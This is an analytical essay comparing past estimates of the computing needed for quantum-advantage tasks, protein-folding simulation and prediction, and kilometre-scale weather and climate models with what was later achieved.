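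The compute error is the largest so far. Each slice took 1.1 × 10^14 operations, so the whole run took about 5.6 × 10^17. Google estimated that its own servers would need 5 × 10^13 core-hours, which is 1.8 × 10^27 operations if a core performs 10^10 FLOP/s. Summit would perform about 5 × 10^28 operations in 10,000 years at its Linpack speed. The error is between +9.5 and +11 orders of magnitude, or about 0.8 less without the selection step. IBM's plan needed about 10^21 operations, so more than half of the reduction, in orders of magnitude, was possible within days of Google's announcement, given enough disk space.

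### Best known cost and lower bound

Google's figure of 10,000 years and Ukawa's formula both estimate how much computing a known method needs, which is only an upper bound on what the task needs. A lower bound requires a proof that every possible algorithm, including those not yet invented, needs at least a certain number of operations. Pan and colleagues objected that Google's figure rested on one particular algorithm and not on a theoretical limit.

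The easily proven lower bound for Sycamore's task is tiny. A computer must write out a million strings of 53 bits, or 53 million bits in total. Google's estimate was about 20 orders of magnitude higher, which left room for someone to find a better method. Researchers have closed about half of that gap.

Computer scientists have good reasons to think that the number of operations needed to simulate random circuits grows exponentially with circuit size. Even a proof of that would not establish how many operations one 53-qubit circuit needs, because an exponential can start from a small number and grow slowly. In lattice QCD, the number of operations rose with the cube of the inverse quark mass for the algorithms of 2001, but nobody had shown that this was true of every possible algorithm.

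Repeating an estimate with the same kind of method doesn't help much either. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) tested its calculator of the computation required on five circuits for which Google had published figures, and the results agreed with Google's to within a factor of five. The agreement confirms that both groups are good at finding contraction orders, but it can't rule out a method with fewer operations that neither considered.

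A problem's age may matter too. Lattice physicists had worked on their algorithms for two decades before 2001, and improvements over the next decade cut the number of operations by about three orders of magnitude. Google's circuit was new in 2019, and its designers had chosen it to be hard to simulate with the methods they knew. Within five years, outsiders had cut the number of operations by about ten orders of magnitude. Two cases can't establish a rule, but an estimate deserves less trust when few people have tried to reduce the computation the task needs.

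### Quantum claims since Sycamore

Later random-circuit experiments used more qubits and more cycles, and their estimates have held up better. The published estimate for Zuchongzhi 3.0, a Chinese chip that ran 83 qubits for 32 cycles, is 5.7 × 10^7 years on the Frontier supercomputer, even with unlimited memory. In December 2024 Google announced that its Willow chip had completed in under five minutes a sampling task that would take a leading supercomputer 10^25 years. Simulations of older circuits are still getting faster. *SW-TNC* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more than tenfold speedup for a 60-qubit, 24-cycle Zuchongzhi circuit, but a speedup of that size makes little difference to an estimate of millions of years.

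D-Wave's 2025 claim concerned a different task, simulating a spin glass, which is a collection of tiny magnets with random couplings, while quantum fluctuations fade over a few billionths of a second. The company and its collaborators compared their processor's results with those from matrix product states, a chain-shaped tensor network. A chain is a poor fit for magnets on a two- or three-dimensional grid, so its tables had to grow exponentially with the size of the system. The team estimated that matching the largest experiments would take Frontier millions of years, 700 petabytes of storage and about as much electricity as the world uses in a year.

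Two groups replied the same month. Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, used a network with the same shape as the grid of magnets. They kept the tables small with belief propagation, in which each tensor receives a short summary of the rest of the network from its neighbours. According to Kshetrimayum and colleagues, the method took about an hour on a 50-qubit case that had taken the chain method several days on the same type of processor. It was more accurate than D-Wave's chip on two kinds of grid and about equal on a third. Mauron and Carleo (2025), in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, fitted a compact formula for the quantum state by random sampling. They reported accuracy comparable to the chip's, using an amount of computation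 that grows only polynomially with system size.

In a formal *Comment on* that first reply (2025), D-Wave's researchers answered that the reply had narrowed the range of problems beyond classical reach but had not eliminated it. They had some evidence from *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor* (2025), where belief propagation became less accurate when the fluctuations faded more slowly, especially if the couplings could take only two values.

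By May 2026 D-Wave was basing its case on the biclique, a layout in which every magnet in one half connects to every magnet in the other. With so many connections, tensor networks need too much computation to be practical. In June, Sels answered in *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (2026) with a method that replaces the quantum motion with classical motion from randomised starting points. The method needs little enough computation to handle tens of thousands of qubits, and it gave a scaling exponent of 5.96, where theory predicts 6. However, Sels could check individual cases against exact results only for up to 16 qubits, and the two differed by a few percent at the longest times.

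In September, Wiersema (2026), a co-author of D-Wave's original paper, came close to the chip's accuracy on all four layouts at the sizes for which reference results exist. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* also reports a close match on a 72-magnet biclique, but trouble with larger systems on one three-dimensional grid. The estimate of millions of years applied to a method that others have improved on, so it no longer describes how long D-Wave's task would take on a classical computer. It is still unclear whether any classical method can match the chip on every layout at the largest sizes.

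Google's other recent claim, Quantum Echoes, has not been refuted so far. The Willow chip runs a circuit forward, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backward and measures how far the disturbance has spread. The harder version does this twice. The result is a single number that another quantum computer could check, unlike a set of random strings. Google estimated that Frontier would need 3.2 years for each 65-qubit circuit, about 13,000 times the 2.1 hours the chip needed.

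That ratio is a little over four orders of magnitude, and researchers cut the Sycamore estimate by more than twice as many. Google's own team has since tested belief propagation, an obvious candidate for a faster classical simulation. In *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) found that the method failed with moderate computing resources on circuits of only 23 qubits, because the states contain too much entanglement to compress.

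In November 2026 two papers made progress on a simpler version of the problem, with the qubits in a line instead of on a two-dimensional grid. Lewis (2026) proved in *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D* that a classical computer can efficiently approximate the result of a single echo. Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026) also handled the double echo in *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, and in their tests on a line they tracked the differences between circuits more accurately than Google's chip had on its grid. Their algorithm exploits the fact that most of the complicated contributions cancel out in a chaotic circuit. Physicists had generally seen chaos as the obstacle to such simulations.

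When qubits are arranged in a line, the number of remaining contributions grows only polynomially with the length of the circuit. The number grows faster than any polynomial on Willow's two-dimensional grid, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether their method can be extended to that grid.

| Claim | Estimated classical cost | Best classical reply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
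| Sycamore, 2019 | 10,000 years | 86.4 seconds | overturned |
| Willow random circuits, 2024 | 10^25 years | no full simulation | stands |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0, 2025 | 5.7 × 10^7 years | no full simulation | stands |
| D-Wave spin glasses, 2025 | millions of years | close to the chip where reference results exist | estimate overturned, largest cases disputed |
| Quantum Echoes, 2025 | 3.2 years per circuit | efficient only for qubits in a line | stands |

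## Protein folding: from simulating atoms to learned prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Forecasters have used "protein folding" to mean either simulating how every atom moves as the chain folds or predicting the final shape from the amino acid sequence. In 2020 a learned model largely achieved the prediction goal without attempting the simulation, so forecasts about the two goals need separate scores.

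### Moving every atom

Molecular dynamics treats each atom as a point with a mass and usually an electric charge. A formula called a force field gives the energy of any arrangement of the atoms. In a typical form, it is a sum of four kinds of term:

energy = Σ ½K(b − b0)² + Σ ½K′(θ − θ0)² + Σ twist terms + Σ pairs (A ÷ r^12 − B ÷ r^6 + q1q2 ÷ 4πεr)

The first two terms treat chemical bonds and the angles between them as springs, with natural lengths b0 and angles θ0. The third covers twisting around bonds. The last covers pairs of atoms a distance r apart and combines short-range repulsion, a weak attraction, and the electric force between charges q1 and q2. The slope of the energy gives the force on each atom. The program divides each force by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, moves all the atoms a small step, and repeats the calculation.

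The time steps have to be tiny because hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^−15 seconds). With steps of one femtosecond, simulating a millisecond takes 10^12 steps.

Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the steps must run in order. Extra processors can split up the atoms, but they can't work on different parts of the millisecond at the same time. A bigger computer therefore helps much more with simulating more atoms than with covering a longer time.

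### A forecast of matching nature

In 1990, van Gunsteren and Berendsen estimated that the best simulations ran about 10^15 times slower than nature. With computing power growing tenfold every five to seven years, they expected simulations to match nature's speed in about a century. Their table listed protein folding as taking about a tenth of a second in nature and about 10^9 supercomputer hours, or more than 100,000 years, to simulate. At their ratio of 10^15, simulating that tenth of a second would take about three million years, nearly 30 times as long as the table's figure.

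The growth rate held up well for about two decades. Fitch, Rayshubskiy and colleagues reached 50 nanoseconds a day for a system of 43,222 atoms on IBM's Blue Gene/L in the mid-2000s. That is 1.7 × 10^12 times slower than nature. Tenfold growth every six years implies a factor of 3 × 10^12 for 2005. The comparison is rough because the systems differed in size.

However, simulations can't reach the forecast goal of matching nature's speed, because signals take time to travel through a computer. Parallel processing can add operations per second but can't remove this delay. To keep up with nature, a machine would have to finish a one-femtosecond step in one femtosecond, during which light travels 0.3 micrometres, far less than the width of a chip. Even if each step took only 50 nanoseconds and covered two femtoseconds, the simulation would run 25 million times slower than nature.

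### The 2006 table

A review led by van Gunsteren in 2006 extrapolated much further, assuming tenfold growth every five years. It gave 2029 as the date for simulating a millisecond of a biomolecule in water, 2034 for a nanosecond of a whole *E. coli* bacterium, 2056 for a mammalian cell and 2172 for a human body. The review called these predictions "rather senseless", so it would be unfair to treat them as confident forecasts, but they are still useful because they state a target, a date and a growth rate.

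A simulation reached a millisecond in 2009, 20 years earlier than forecast, on a special-purpose machine called Anton. Growth at the assumed rate from 2006 to 2029 is a factor of about 40,000, so the forecast implies a fairly low starting point of about 25 nanoseconds in 2006. Yong Duan and Peter Kollman had already simulated a microsecond of a small protein in 1998, according to Schlick, Collepardo-Guevara and colleagues (2011), in *Biomolecular modeling and simulation*. The table's forecast seems to be extrapolated from ordinary runs, whereas the Anton simulation was a record.

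The *E. coli* forecast looks close to schedule. The cell has a volume of about a cubic micrometre, and that much water contains about 10^11 atoms. Simulations of a complete virus with one million atoms appeared in 2006. In 2021, Rommie Amaro's group and its collaborators simulated about a billion atoms for a few nanoseconds, in a model of a coronavirus inside an aerosol droplet. That thousandfold growth in 15 years matches the rate assumed in the 2006 review. At the same rate, simulations would grow another hundredfold and reach the size of *E. coli* in 2031.

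Modellers can also reduce the number of particles by replacing small groups of atoms with single beads. In 2023, Jan Stevens and colleagues used this method to model an entire minimal bacterium, with 561 million beads representing more than six billion atoms. The model lacks atomic detail, so it doesn't meet the 2034 target. A minimal bacterium is also much smaller than *E. coli*.

Biologists would learn little about how a cell works from reaching that target. In a nanosecond, a typical protein in *E. coli* drifts about a quarter of a nanometre, less than the length of one amino acid. Crossing the cell takes on the order of ten milliseconds, ten million times as long. Computers can therefore become able to simulate the required number of atoms on time, but only for a period far too short for most biology. The modellers would also have to know every molecule's starting position.

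### Blue Gene's year on a petaflop machine

IBM announced Blue Gene in December 1999 as a $100 million project to build a petaflop computer within about five years. The machine was to have a million processors, each performing a billion operations a second, according to the company announcement that Rible (1999) reposted in *here 'they' go again*. Computerworld reported that the machine's first job, modelling how a protein of 324 amino acids folds, would take a year. The fastest computers of the day would have needed more than 1,000 years. A 2002 lecture slide, *Grand Challenges*, gives IBM's target as a 300-amino-acid protein, in water, that folds in a millisecond.

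A petaflop machine performs 3.2 × 10^22 operations in a year, which is close to what a simple count suggests the simulation would need. A protein of that size and the surrounding water might contain 30,000 atoms, which form about 450 million pairs. Over 10^12 steps, there would be about 70 operations per pair per step, a reasonable number for calculating one force. Computerworld described the work as a trillion calculations for each of a billion ways to fold, which comes to only 10^21. This may be a garbled version of a trillion steps and a billion pairs.

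If IBM did count every pair, it left out a shortcut that programs already used. In 1990, Van Gunsteren and Berendsen described how programs calculated direct forces only between atoms closer than a cutoff of six to nine ångströms (0.6 to 0.9 nanometres). Later programs handled the remaining electric forces on a coarse grid. Even a longer cutoff of 13 ångströms leaves each atom with about 900 neighbours instead of 30,000, which removes 97% of the direct pairs.

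IBM chose protein folding partly to suit its planned machine. Dave Turek, an IBM executive, said that the company never intended Blue Gene to be only a protein-folding machine. IBM wanted an application that everybody could understand and that needed a petaflop. A company that chooses a problem to fit a planned machine has little reason to look for a way to solve it on a smaller one, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong. *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) reported that by August 2003 IBM was also recruiting users in climate research, financial analysis, weapons research and earthquake prediction.

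### What Blue Gene did

The first version, Blue Gene/L, fell short of a petaflop. *IBM Blue Gene Supercomputer* (Gara and Moreira, 2011) lists a peak of 5.6 gigaflops per node. The largest installation, at Livermore, eventually had 104 racks of 1,024 nodes, for a peak of nearly 0.6 petaflops. Fitch and his co-authors used 16,384 nodes, with a combined peak of 92 teraflops. At 50 nanoseconds a day, simulating a millisecond would have taken 55 years. Even if the program had sped up perfectly on a petaflop machine, the simulation would have taken five years instead of the one year forecast.

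It would not have sped up in proportion to the number of nodes. With 43,222 atoms on 16,384 nodes, each node already handled fewer than three atoms and spent most of its time exchanging data and waiting, so more nodes would have helped little. Better software could help more. In 2006, a program called Desmond ran a standard benchmark slightly faster on about 2,000 ordinary processors than IBM's program had on 32,000 Blue Gene/L processors.

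IBM's researchers did use Blue Gene for protein science. Fitch (2007) reports that most of the biology on the company's largest installation was molecular simulation, including work on folding mechanisms and proteins in cell membranes. Anton's developers compiled a list of long protein simulations in 2009, and the longest Blue Gene/L runs on it covered two microseconds of simulated time. Those runs simulated rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein in the eye, rather than a chain folding from scratch. IBM says researchers elsewhere used Blue Gene systems to simulate radioactive decay, aircraft, the brain and the climate.

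Blue Gene was also used to predict finished shapes. In 2006, researchers ran a program called Rosetta on a Blue Gene system with 40,000 processors and completed a prediction in under three hours that had previously taken weeks (Mueller, *SDSC Helps Speed High-Tech Drug Design*, 2006). Rosetta assembles candidate shapes from fragments of known proteins and scores them, without simulating the chain's movement over time. Even at peak speed, the run would have used at most 1.2 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of IBM's estimate for one folding event. Rosetta's predictions were often inaccurate, but anyone who wanted a shape already had a reason not to plan for a full simulation.

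### A machine built for one calculation

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designed Anton only for molecular dynamics. The first 512-chip Anton began work in October 2008. A year later, Shaw, Dror and colleagues reported a run of 1,031 microseconds in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*. The longest previous all-atom protein simulation had covered ten microseconds and took more than three months of supercomputer time. Anton simulated more than 15 microseconds a day, or a millisecond in about ten weeks, which was about 100 times as fast as good programs on the fastest general-purpose machines.

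On the designers' benchmark, an ordinary processor spent 64% of its time calculating forces between nearby atoms, so they gave each Anton chip 32 circuits that could calculate such forces and little else. They then changed the method to suit the circuits by increasing the cutoff, the distance within which atoms count as nearby. This meant calculating forces for more pairs of atoms, but it allowed a coarser grid for the long-range forces, which reduced communication between chips. The change increased the time per step from 88.5 to 184.5 milliseconds on an ordinary core but cut it from 39.2 to 15.4 microseconds on Anton.

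Anton therefore became faster by doing more arithmetic. This kind of gain doesn't show up in a forecast stated in operations, where the larger cutoff looks like waste. Fast communication mattered as much as the special circuits. A message between neighbouring chips took tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds in a typical cluster.

The hundredfold lead equals ten years of growth at the rate in the 2006 table, which accounts for half of the 20 years by which the millisecond simulation came early. The other half came from the table's low starting point and from using a dedicated machine for weeks on one run.

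### Watching proteins fold

The millisecond run simulated BPTI, a small protein that was already folded at the start. The protein moved between a few distinct shapes but never unfolded and refolded. *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (Shaw, 2010) describes folding runs that started from fully extended chains. A fragment called FiP35 reached its known shape after 38 microseconds, and a small protein called villin after 68. In two further runs of 100 microseconds each, FiP35 folded or unfolded 15 times. Its average folding time was 10 microseconds, close to the measured 14.

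A year later, *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) reported the same for 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. The runs covered about eight milliseconds of simulated time and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For eight of the proteins, the typical simulated folded shape was within two ångströms of the experimental one. One of the proteins originally chosen was unstable in the simulation, and the team replaced it with a relative.

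These results don't meet IBM's target. The proteins had far fewer than 300 amino acids, and the team chose them because they fold quickly. A 1990 forecast assumed that folding takes a tenth of a second, and IBM's plan assumed a millisecond, but the protein that Anton folded took about ten microseconds. Those differences in duration alone change the required compute by a factor of about 10,000, before accounting for the number of atoms.

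Getting the forces right was a separate problem. In 2008, another team simulated FiP35 for ten microseconds and failed to fold it. Researchers later attributed the failure to inaccuracies in the force field, not the length of the run. The Anton team succeeded in 2010 with a modified force field, but its simulated FiP35 melted at a temperature about 40 degrees higher than the real protein does. In the 2011 study, the team used a different force field, which it had adjusted to work across several types of protein.

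A count of operations leaves out errors in the force field, which is an approximation fitted to measurements. A small error can favour the wrong shape however long the simulation runs. Faster machines helped to expose this problem, because short runs ended before anyone could tell whether the protein would fold. In lattice QCD, by contrast, physicists knew the equations and needed a way to solve them with less computation.

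Another approach replaces one long simulation, which must run in order, with many short, independent ones. Folding occurs at random times, so if a protein takes ten microseconds to fold on average, 1,000 separate runs of 100 nanoseconds should contain about ten folding events, provided that folding has no long preparatory stage. The Folding@home project sent such runs to volunteers' computers, and in 2001 it reported a total of 38 microseconds of simulated time for a fragment of 16 amino acids.

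Short runs can mislead, though. Several studies of proteins like FiP35 used simulations shorter than the folding time and concluded that these proteins fold along many parallel routes. In Anton's long runs, nearly every folding event followed the same order, with one end of the protein forming first. Saving time with shorter runs may therefore have changed the conclusion about how these proteins fold.

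### Scoring the simulation forecasts

The sign of the error in IBM's estimate depends on what the estimate is supposed to measure. On the Anton team's benchmark of about 24,000 atoms, one ordinary core took 88.5 milliseconds per step. If the core performed five billion operations a second, simulating a millisecond in two-femtosecond steps would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, or about 4 × 10^20 for a system nearly twice as large. By this measure, IBM's figure was roughly 100 times the arithmetic needed, a compute error of about +2.

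IBM's estimate was too low for the machine time needed on the computer it planned to use. The 55 years on Blue Gene/L amount to 1.6 × 10^23 operations at peak speed, five times IBM's figure, for a compute error of −0.7. The program used well under 1% of the machine's peak, so the calculation itself needed fewer operations than IBM had estimated.

Both scores are for simulating a millisecond. Folding a 300-amino-acid protein has no compute score because none of these teams attempted it at full length.

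| Forecast | Target | Forecast year | Outcome | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Gunsteren and Berendsen, 1990 | Simulate as fast as nature | about 2090 | 5.2 of 15 orders of magnitude gained by 2009 | open |
| IBM, 1999 | Fold a protein of about 300 amino acids | about 2006 | 80 amino acids by 2011 | below −5 |
| 2006 review | A millisecond of a biomolecule in water | 2029 | 2009 | +20 |
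| 2006 review | A nanosecond of *E. coli* | 2034 | 1% of the atoms by 2021 | open |
| Schlick and colleagues, 2011 | One second of simulation | 2015 | not reached by 2015 | negative |

The last forecast shows how much a record can distort a trend. Schlick and colleagues wrote that "simple extrapolation" suggested one-second simulations by 2015. Simulations had grown from a microsecond in 1998 to a millisecond in 2009, or tenfold every 3.7 years. At that rate, they would have reached a second in about 2020. Reaching it by 2015 would have required an even larger jump than the one from ordinary supercomputers to Anton. Simulating one second on the first Anton would have taken 183 years.

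A University of Groningen press release, *Protein simulation can be done three times as fast* (innovations-report), made a more modest forecast that was also too optimistic. It estimated that simulating a millisecond of folding would take 200 years on the fastest Pentium and two years on a supercomputer, and predicted that the time would fall to one week within ten years. The Groningen researchers had sped up simulations by leaving out forces involving hydrogen atoms and lengthening the time step from two femtoseconds to seven.

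That implies tenfold growth every five years, which is a sensible rate, but the forecast's starting speed for the Pentium was too high. A Pentium that needed 200 years to simulate a millisecond would cover 14 nanoseconds a day. On the 2009 benchmark, a much newer processor core would have covered about seven nanoseconds a day, even with seven-femtosecond steps. General-purpose supercomputers in 2009 would still have needed nearly two decades to simulate a millisecond.

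### Predicting the shape without the motion

John Jumper, who co-wrote the 2010 Anton study, later led the work on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. In 2020 it won CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, compared with nearly three for the next best team.

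AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating folding. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Pairs of positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein.

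A neural network keeps two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one of estimates of how each pair of amino acids is related. Over 48 rounds, it uses each table to revise the other, taking into account geometric constraints. For example, if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A second part of the network turns the result into positions for all the atoms. The program then feeds its answer back in and repeats the process a few times. These rounds don't correspond to stages in the protein's physical folding.

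DeepMind trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about 11 days. The chips could perform at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, less than a quarter of what IBM had estimated for folding one protein once. In its most thorough setting, the trained network then took about nine minutes on one GPU, and at most 7 × 10^16 operations, to predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids. A faster setting was almost as accurate and took about one minute and at most 8 × 10^15 operations. These operation counts exclude the database search.

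| What is compared with IBM's 3.2 × 10^22 operations | Operations | Compute error |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta on Blue Gene, 2006 | at most 1.2 × 10^18 | at least +4.4 |
| Training AlphaFold 2 | at most 7.5 × 10^21 | at least +0.6 |
| One AlphaFold 2 prediction, thorough setting | at most 7 × 10^16 | at least +5.7 |
| One AlphaFold 2 prediction, fast setting | at most 8 × 10^15 | at least +6.6 |

All four scores are for predicting a protein's shape. IBM had described a different calculation, following a protein as it folds, and AlphaFold 2 gets no score for that. For a biologist who only needed the structure, though, AlphaFold 2 reduced the computation needed per protein by about six orders of magnitude, and it only had to be trained once. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

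The shortcut also depended on data, which the operation count doesn't include. DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive begun in 1971 that by then held about 170,000 structures found by experiment. The network also used databases of protein sequences, which grew enormously once DNA sequencing became cheap. Its accuracy drops considerably for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. A petaflop machine alone could not have produced this result in 1999, because most of the sequences and many of the structures had not yet been determined.

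A predicted structure also leaves out much of what the simulations were meant to show. It doesn't show the folding pathway or how long folding takes. It usually shows one shape, although many proteins work by switching between several. IBM had justified Blue Gene partly by the need to understand diseases in which proteins misfold, and the structure of a correctly folded protein doesn't show how folding goes wrong.

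### Learning how proteins move

Learned models have since begun to cover some of that motion. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, generates many different shapes of the same protein, in roughly the proportions found in nature. It can produce thousands of independent samples an hour on a single GPU. It draws each sample separately, so there is no need to run a simulation until the protein changes from one shape to another.

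BioEmu's typical error in predicting the balance between folded and unfolded protein is about one kilocalorie per mole, which at room temperature changes the predicted ratio of the two by a factor of about five. Its predictions are accurate enough to tell a stable protein from an unstable one, but not to resolve small differences in stability.

BioEmu's training data combined predicted structures, laboratory measurements of stability, and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics. That much simulation would have taken the first Anton about 36 years. Studying a new protein with BioEmu takes little computing because others have already run the long simulations, but the model can inherit errors from their force fields. Its samples have no order in time, so they show which shapes a protein takes but not how quickly it moves between them. Measuring a folding rate or following a pathway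 still requires a simulation or an experiment.

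## Weather and climate: finer grids, then learned models

Weather forecasting, like protein science, has moved from simulation to learned prediction, but its first estimate of required computing power dates from 1922. That year the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, which explained how human computers could forecast the weather by arithmetic. He divided the atmosphere into columns of air and used the laws of motion to calculate how the pressure and wind in each would change over the next few hours.

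### Richardson's 64,000 people

Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, retraces the estimate. Richardson covered the globe with 3,200 columns on a grid of 200-kilometre squares. He left out 1,200 of them in the tropics, where he thought people often knew the weather in advance. With a time step of three hours, 32 people could just keep pace with the weather in each remaining column:

32 people × 2,000 columns = 64,000 people

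Richardson's estimate of 64,000 people assumed too few columns. His grid had 128 squares around each circle of latitude and 100 from pole to pole, or 12,800 in all. He treated the squares in pairs, one for the air's mass and one for its momentum, so the whole globe had 6,400 pairs and needed 204,800 people. Lynch suspects that Richardson was thinking of the northern hemisphere alone, for which 64,000 is correct. But Richardson wrote that the estimate was for the whole globe, which made it too low by a factor of 3.2. A forecast that only keeps pace with the weather is also useless, and Lynch calculates that working five times faster would have taken more than a million people.

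Richardson tested his method by hand on the weather of 20 May 1910, while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. He calculated that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, but it hardly changed. A rise that large is about the difference between average sea-level pressure and the lowest ever measured in a typhoon.

The fault in Richardson's forecast was in the starting data, so more people would not have helped. Over large areas, the forces on the air almost cancel, and wind and pressure stay close to balance. Small measurement errors upset that balance, and the equations then produce large, fast waves that the real atmosphere doesn't contain. Lynch finds no flaw in the method, which is essentially the one physics models use today. Richardson had estimated the arithmetic but left out the work of preparing consistent starting data.

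### The first computer forecasts

In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, working with the mathematician John von Neumann, made the first weather forecasts by electronic computer. They used ENIAC, one of the earliest such machines, and a much simpler equation than Richardson's:

rate of change of (ζ + f), following the air = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground and f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation. The equation treats the atmosphere as a single layer with one unknown quantity, so wind and pressure can't be inconsistent, and the false waves that ruined Richardson's forecast can't arise. According to History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather*, the grid had 270 points about 700 kilometres apart and a time step of three hours. Each 24-hour forecast took about a day to compute, so ENIAC just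 kept pace with the weather, as Richardson's 64,000 people would have done, but it covered only one region and in far less detail.

The results were good enough that weather services began issuing computer forecasts within about five years. In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch later recomputed all four forecasts and found they had some skill when checked against modern reconstructions of the weather on those days. The main part of a 24-hour forecast took 30 milliseconds on his laptop, about three million times faster than in 1950. In *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, Lynch and Lynch repeated one of the forecasts on a mobile phone.

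### What a finer grid costs

Forecasters used the extra speed mainly for finer grids, which need far more computation. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of ICON, a global model developed mostly in Germany and Switzerland, one with a 10-kilometre grid and the other with a 1.25-kilometre grid. The finer version has 64 times as many columns, and its atmosphere needs a time step of 10 seconds instead of 75. Both have 90 layers of air, so the finer version needs about 480 times as much computation to simulate the same period.

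Climate researchers also need many runs. They compare different paths for greenhouse gas emissions, and they repeat each run from slightly different starting conditions to separate the effect of the gases from chance. Klocke and colleagues give the example of two emission paths with three 30-year runs of each. Those 180 simulated years would occupy roughly the whole of JUPITER, Germany's exaflop supercomputer, for half a year.

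Modellers measure speed in simulated days per day, the number of days of weather a model covers in one day of computing. Klocke and colleagues estimate that about 30 is enough to study the daily cycle, about 300 to study differences between years, and about 3,000 to study changes over centuries.

### When kilometre-scale models were expected

Many climate scientists wanted a grid of about one kilometre because it can represent thunderstorms directly. A coarser model has to estimate the combined effect of the storms in a grid cell from rules fitted to observations or to finer simulations. In May 2008, scientists at the World Modelling Summit in Reading, England, called for climate computers at least a thousand times as powerful as the existing ones.

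The same year, Wehner and colleagues estimated that an atmosphere model with a 1.6-kilometre grid would need a sustained speed of at least ten petaflops to run 1,000 times faster than real time. They proposed building the machine from 20 million simple, low-power processors. According to Berkeley Lab's *Radical Computer*, the machine would have a peak speed of 200 petaflops, cost $75 million and draw less than 4 megawatts. Berkeley Lab put a conventional machine for the same job at about $1 billion and 200 megawatts.

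In 2019, Thomas Schulthess and colleagues compared that ambition with the best European models. On nearly 5,000 GPU nodes, the models were 100 to 250 times too slow to simulate a year per day on a one-kilometre grid. Global models have since come much closer to that target.

| Model | Machine | Grid (km) | What it simulates | Simulated days per day | Rescaled to 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
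| SCREAM (US) | most of Frontier | 3.25 | atmosphere, land | 458 | 26 |
| NICAM (Japan) | a quarter of Fugaku | 3.5 | atmosphere, land | about 365 | 17 |
| ICON | nearly all of Lumi, in Finland | 1.25 | atmosphere, land, ocean | 69 | 69 |
| ICON, 2025 | most of JUPITER | 1.25 | the same, plus vegetation and carbon | 145.7 | 145.7 |

The last column assumes that the compute required grows with the cube of the refinement. It also compares machines of very different sizes, so it ranks whole runs rather than programs.

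The 2025 speed comes from a test of only three simulated hours, which take 74 seconds at that speed. Klocke and colleagues left out the start-up time and wrote no output during the test. They planned a follow-up run of 13 simulated months, which would take less than three days at the same speed. Longer global runs still use coarser grids. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) analysed 30-year simulations with grids of 9 and 10 kilometres.

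### Scoring the kilometre-scale forecasts

Wehner and colleagues underestimated the computing power they would need. By the cube rule, ICON on their 1.6-kilometre grid would simulate about 300 days per day on JUPITER, less than a third of the 1,000 they wanted. Reaching 1,000 would take nearly three exaflops, but they proposed a machine with a peak of 200 petaflops, which gives a compute error of −1.1. Part of the gap arises because ICON has 90 layers of air and their estimate assumed 26. Allowing for the extra layers reduces the error to −0.6.

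Both scores are based on the assumption that a machine three times as large would run the model three times as fast, which is too optimistic. When Klocke and colleagues used ten times as many of JUPITER's chips, ICON ran only 4.5 times faster because each chip spent more of its time exchanging data, as in the protein simulations on Blue Gene.

One estimate of electrical power was too high and the other too low. The JUPITER chips that ran ICON have a combined power limit of 14 megawatts, so simulating 1,000 days per day would take about 46 megawatts. That is less than a quarter of the estimate for a conventional machine and more than ten times the estimate for the special one, which nobody built.

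Wehner and colleagues correctly predicted that the hardware would arrive before a credible model. Summit reached a peak of 200 petaflops in 2018, seven years before the JUPITER run. ICON no longer relies on the older code's assumption that gravity and vertical pressure differences balance.

The gap that Schulthess and colleagues described has mostly closed. On a grid of exactly one kilometre, ICON would simulate about 75 days per day of running time on JUPITER, a fifth of their goal. Nearly all of the improvement came from a larger machine, since the part of JUPITER that ran ICON is about 45 times as fast on Linpack as the machine they had used.

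In March 2025, the plan for an international comparison of high-resolution models treated simulations of the carbon cycle as out of reach even at 10 kilometres. Within months, Klocke and colleagues had included the carbon cycle in a simulation at 1.25 kilometres. They ran the ocean and its chemistry on the ordinary processors beside JUPITER's GPUs, which would otherwise have been mostly idle, so these parts added almost nothing to the run time.

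| Forecast | What it said | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World Modelling Summit, 2008 | at least 1,000 times more computing power needed | JUPITER is 1,000 times as fast as the top machine of June 2008, and still short of a simulated year per day |
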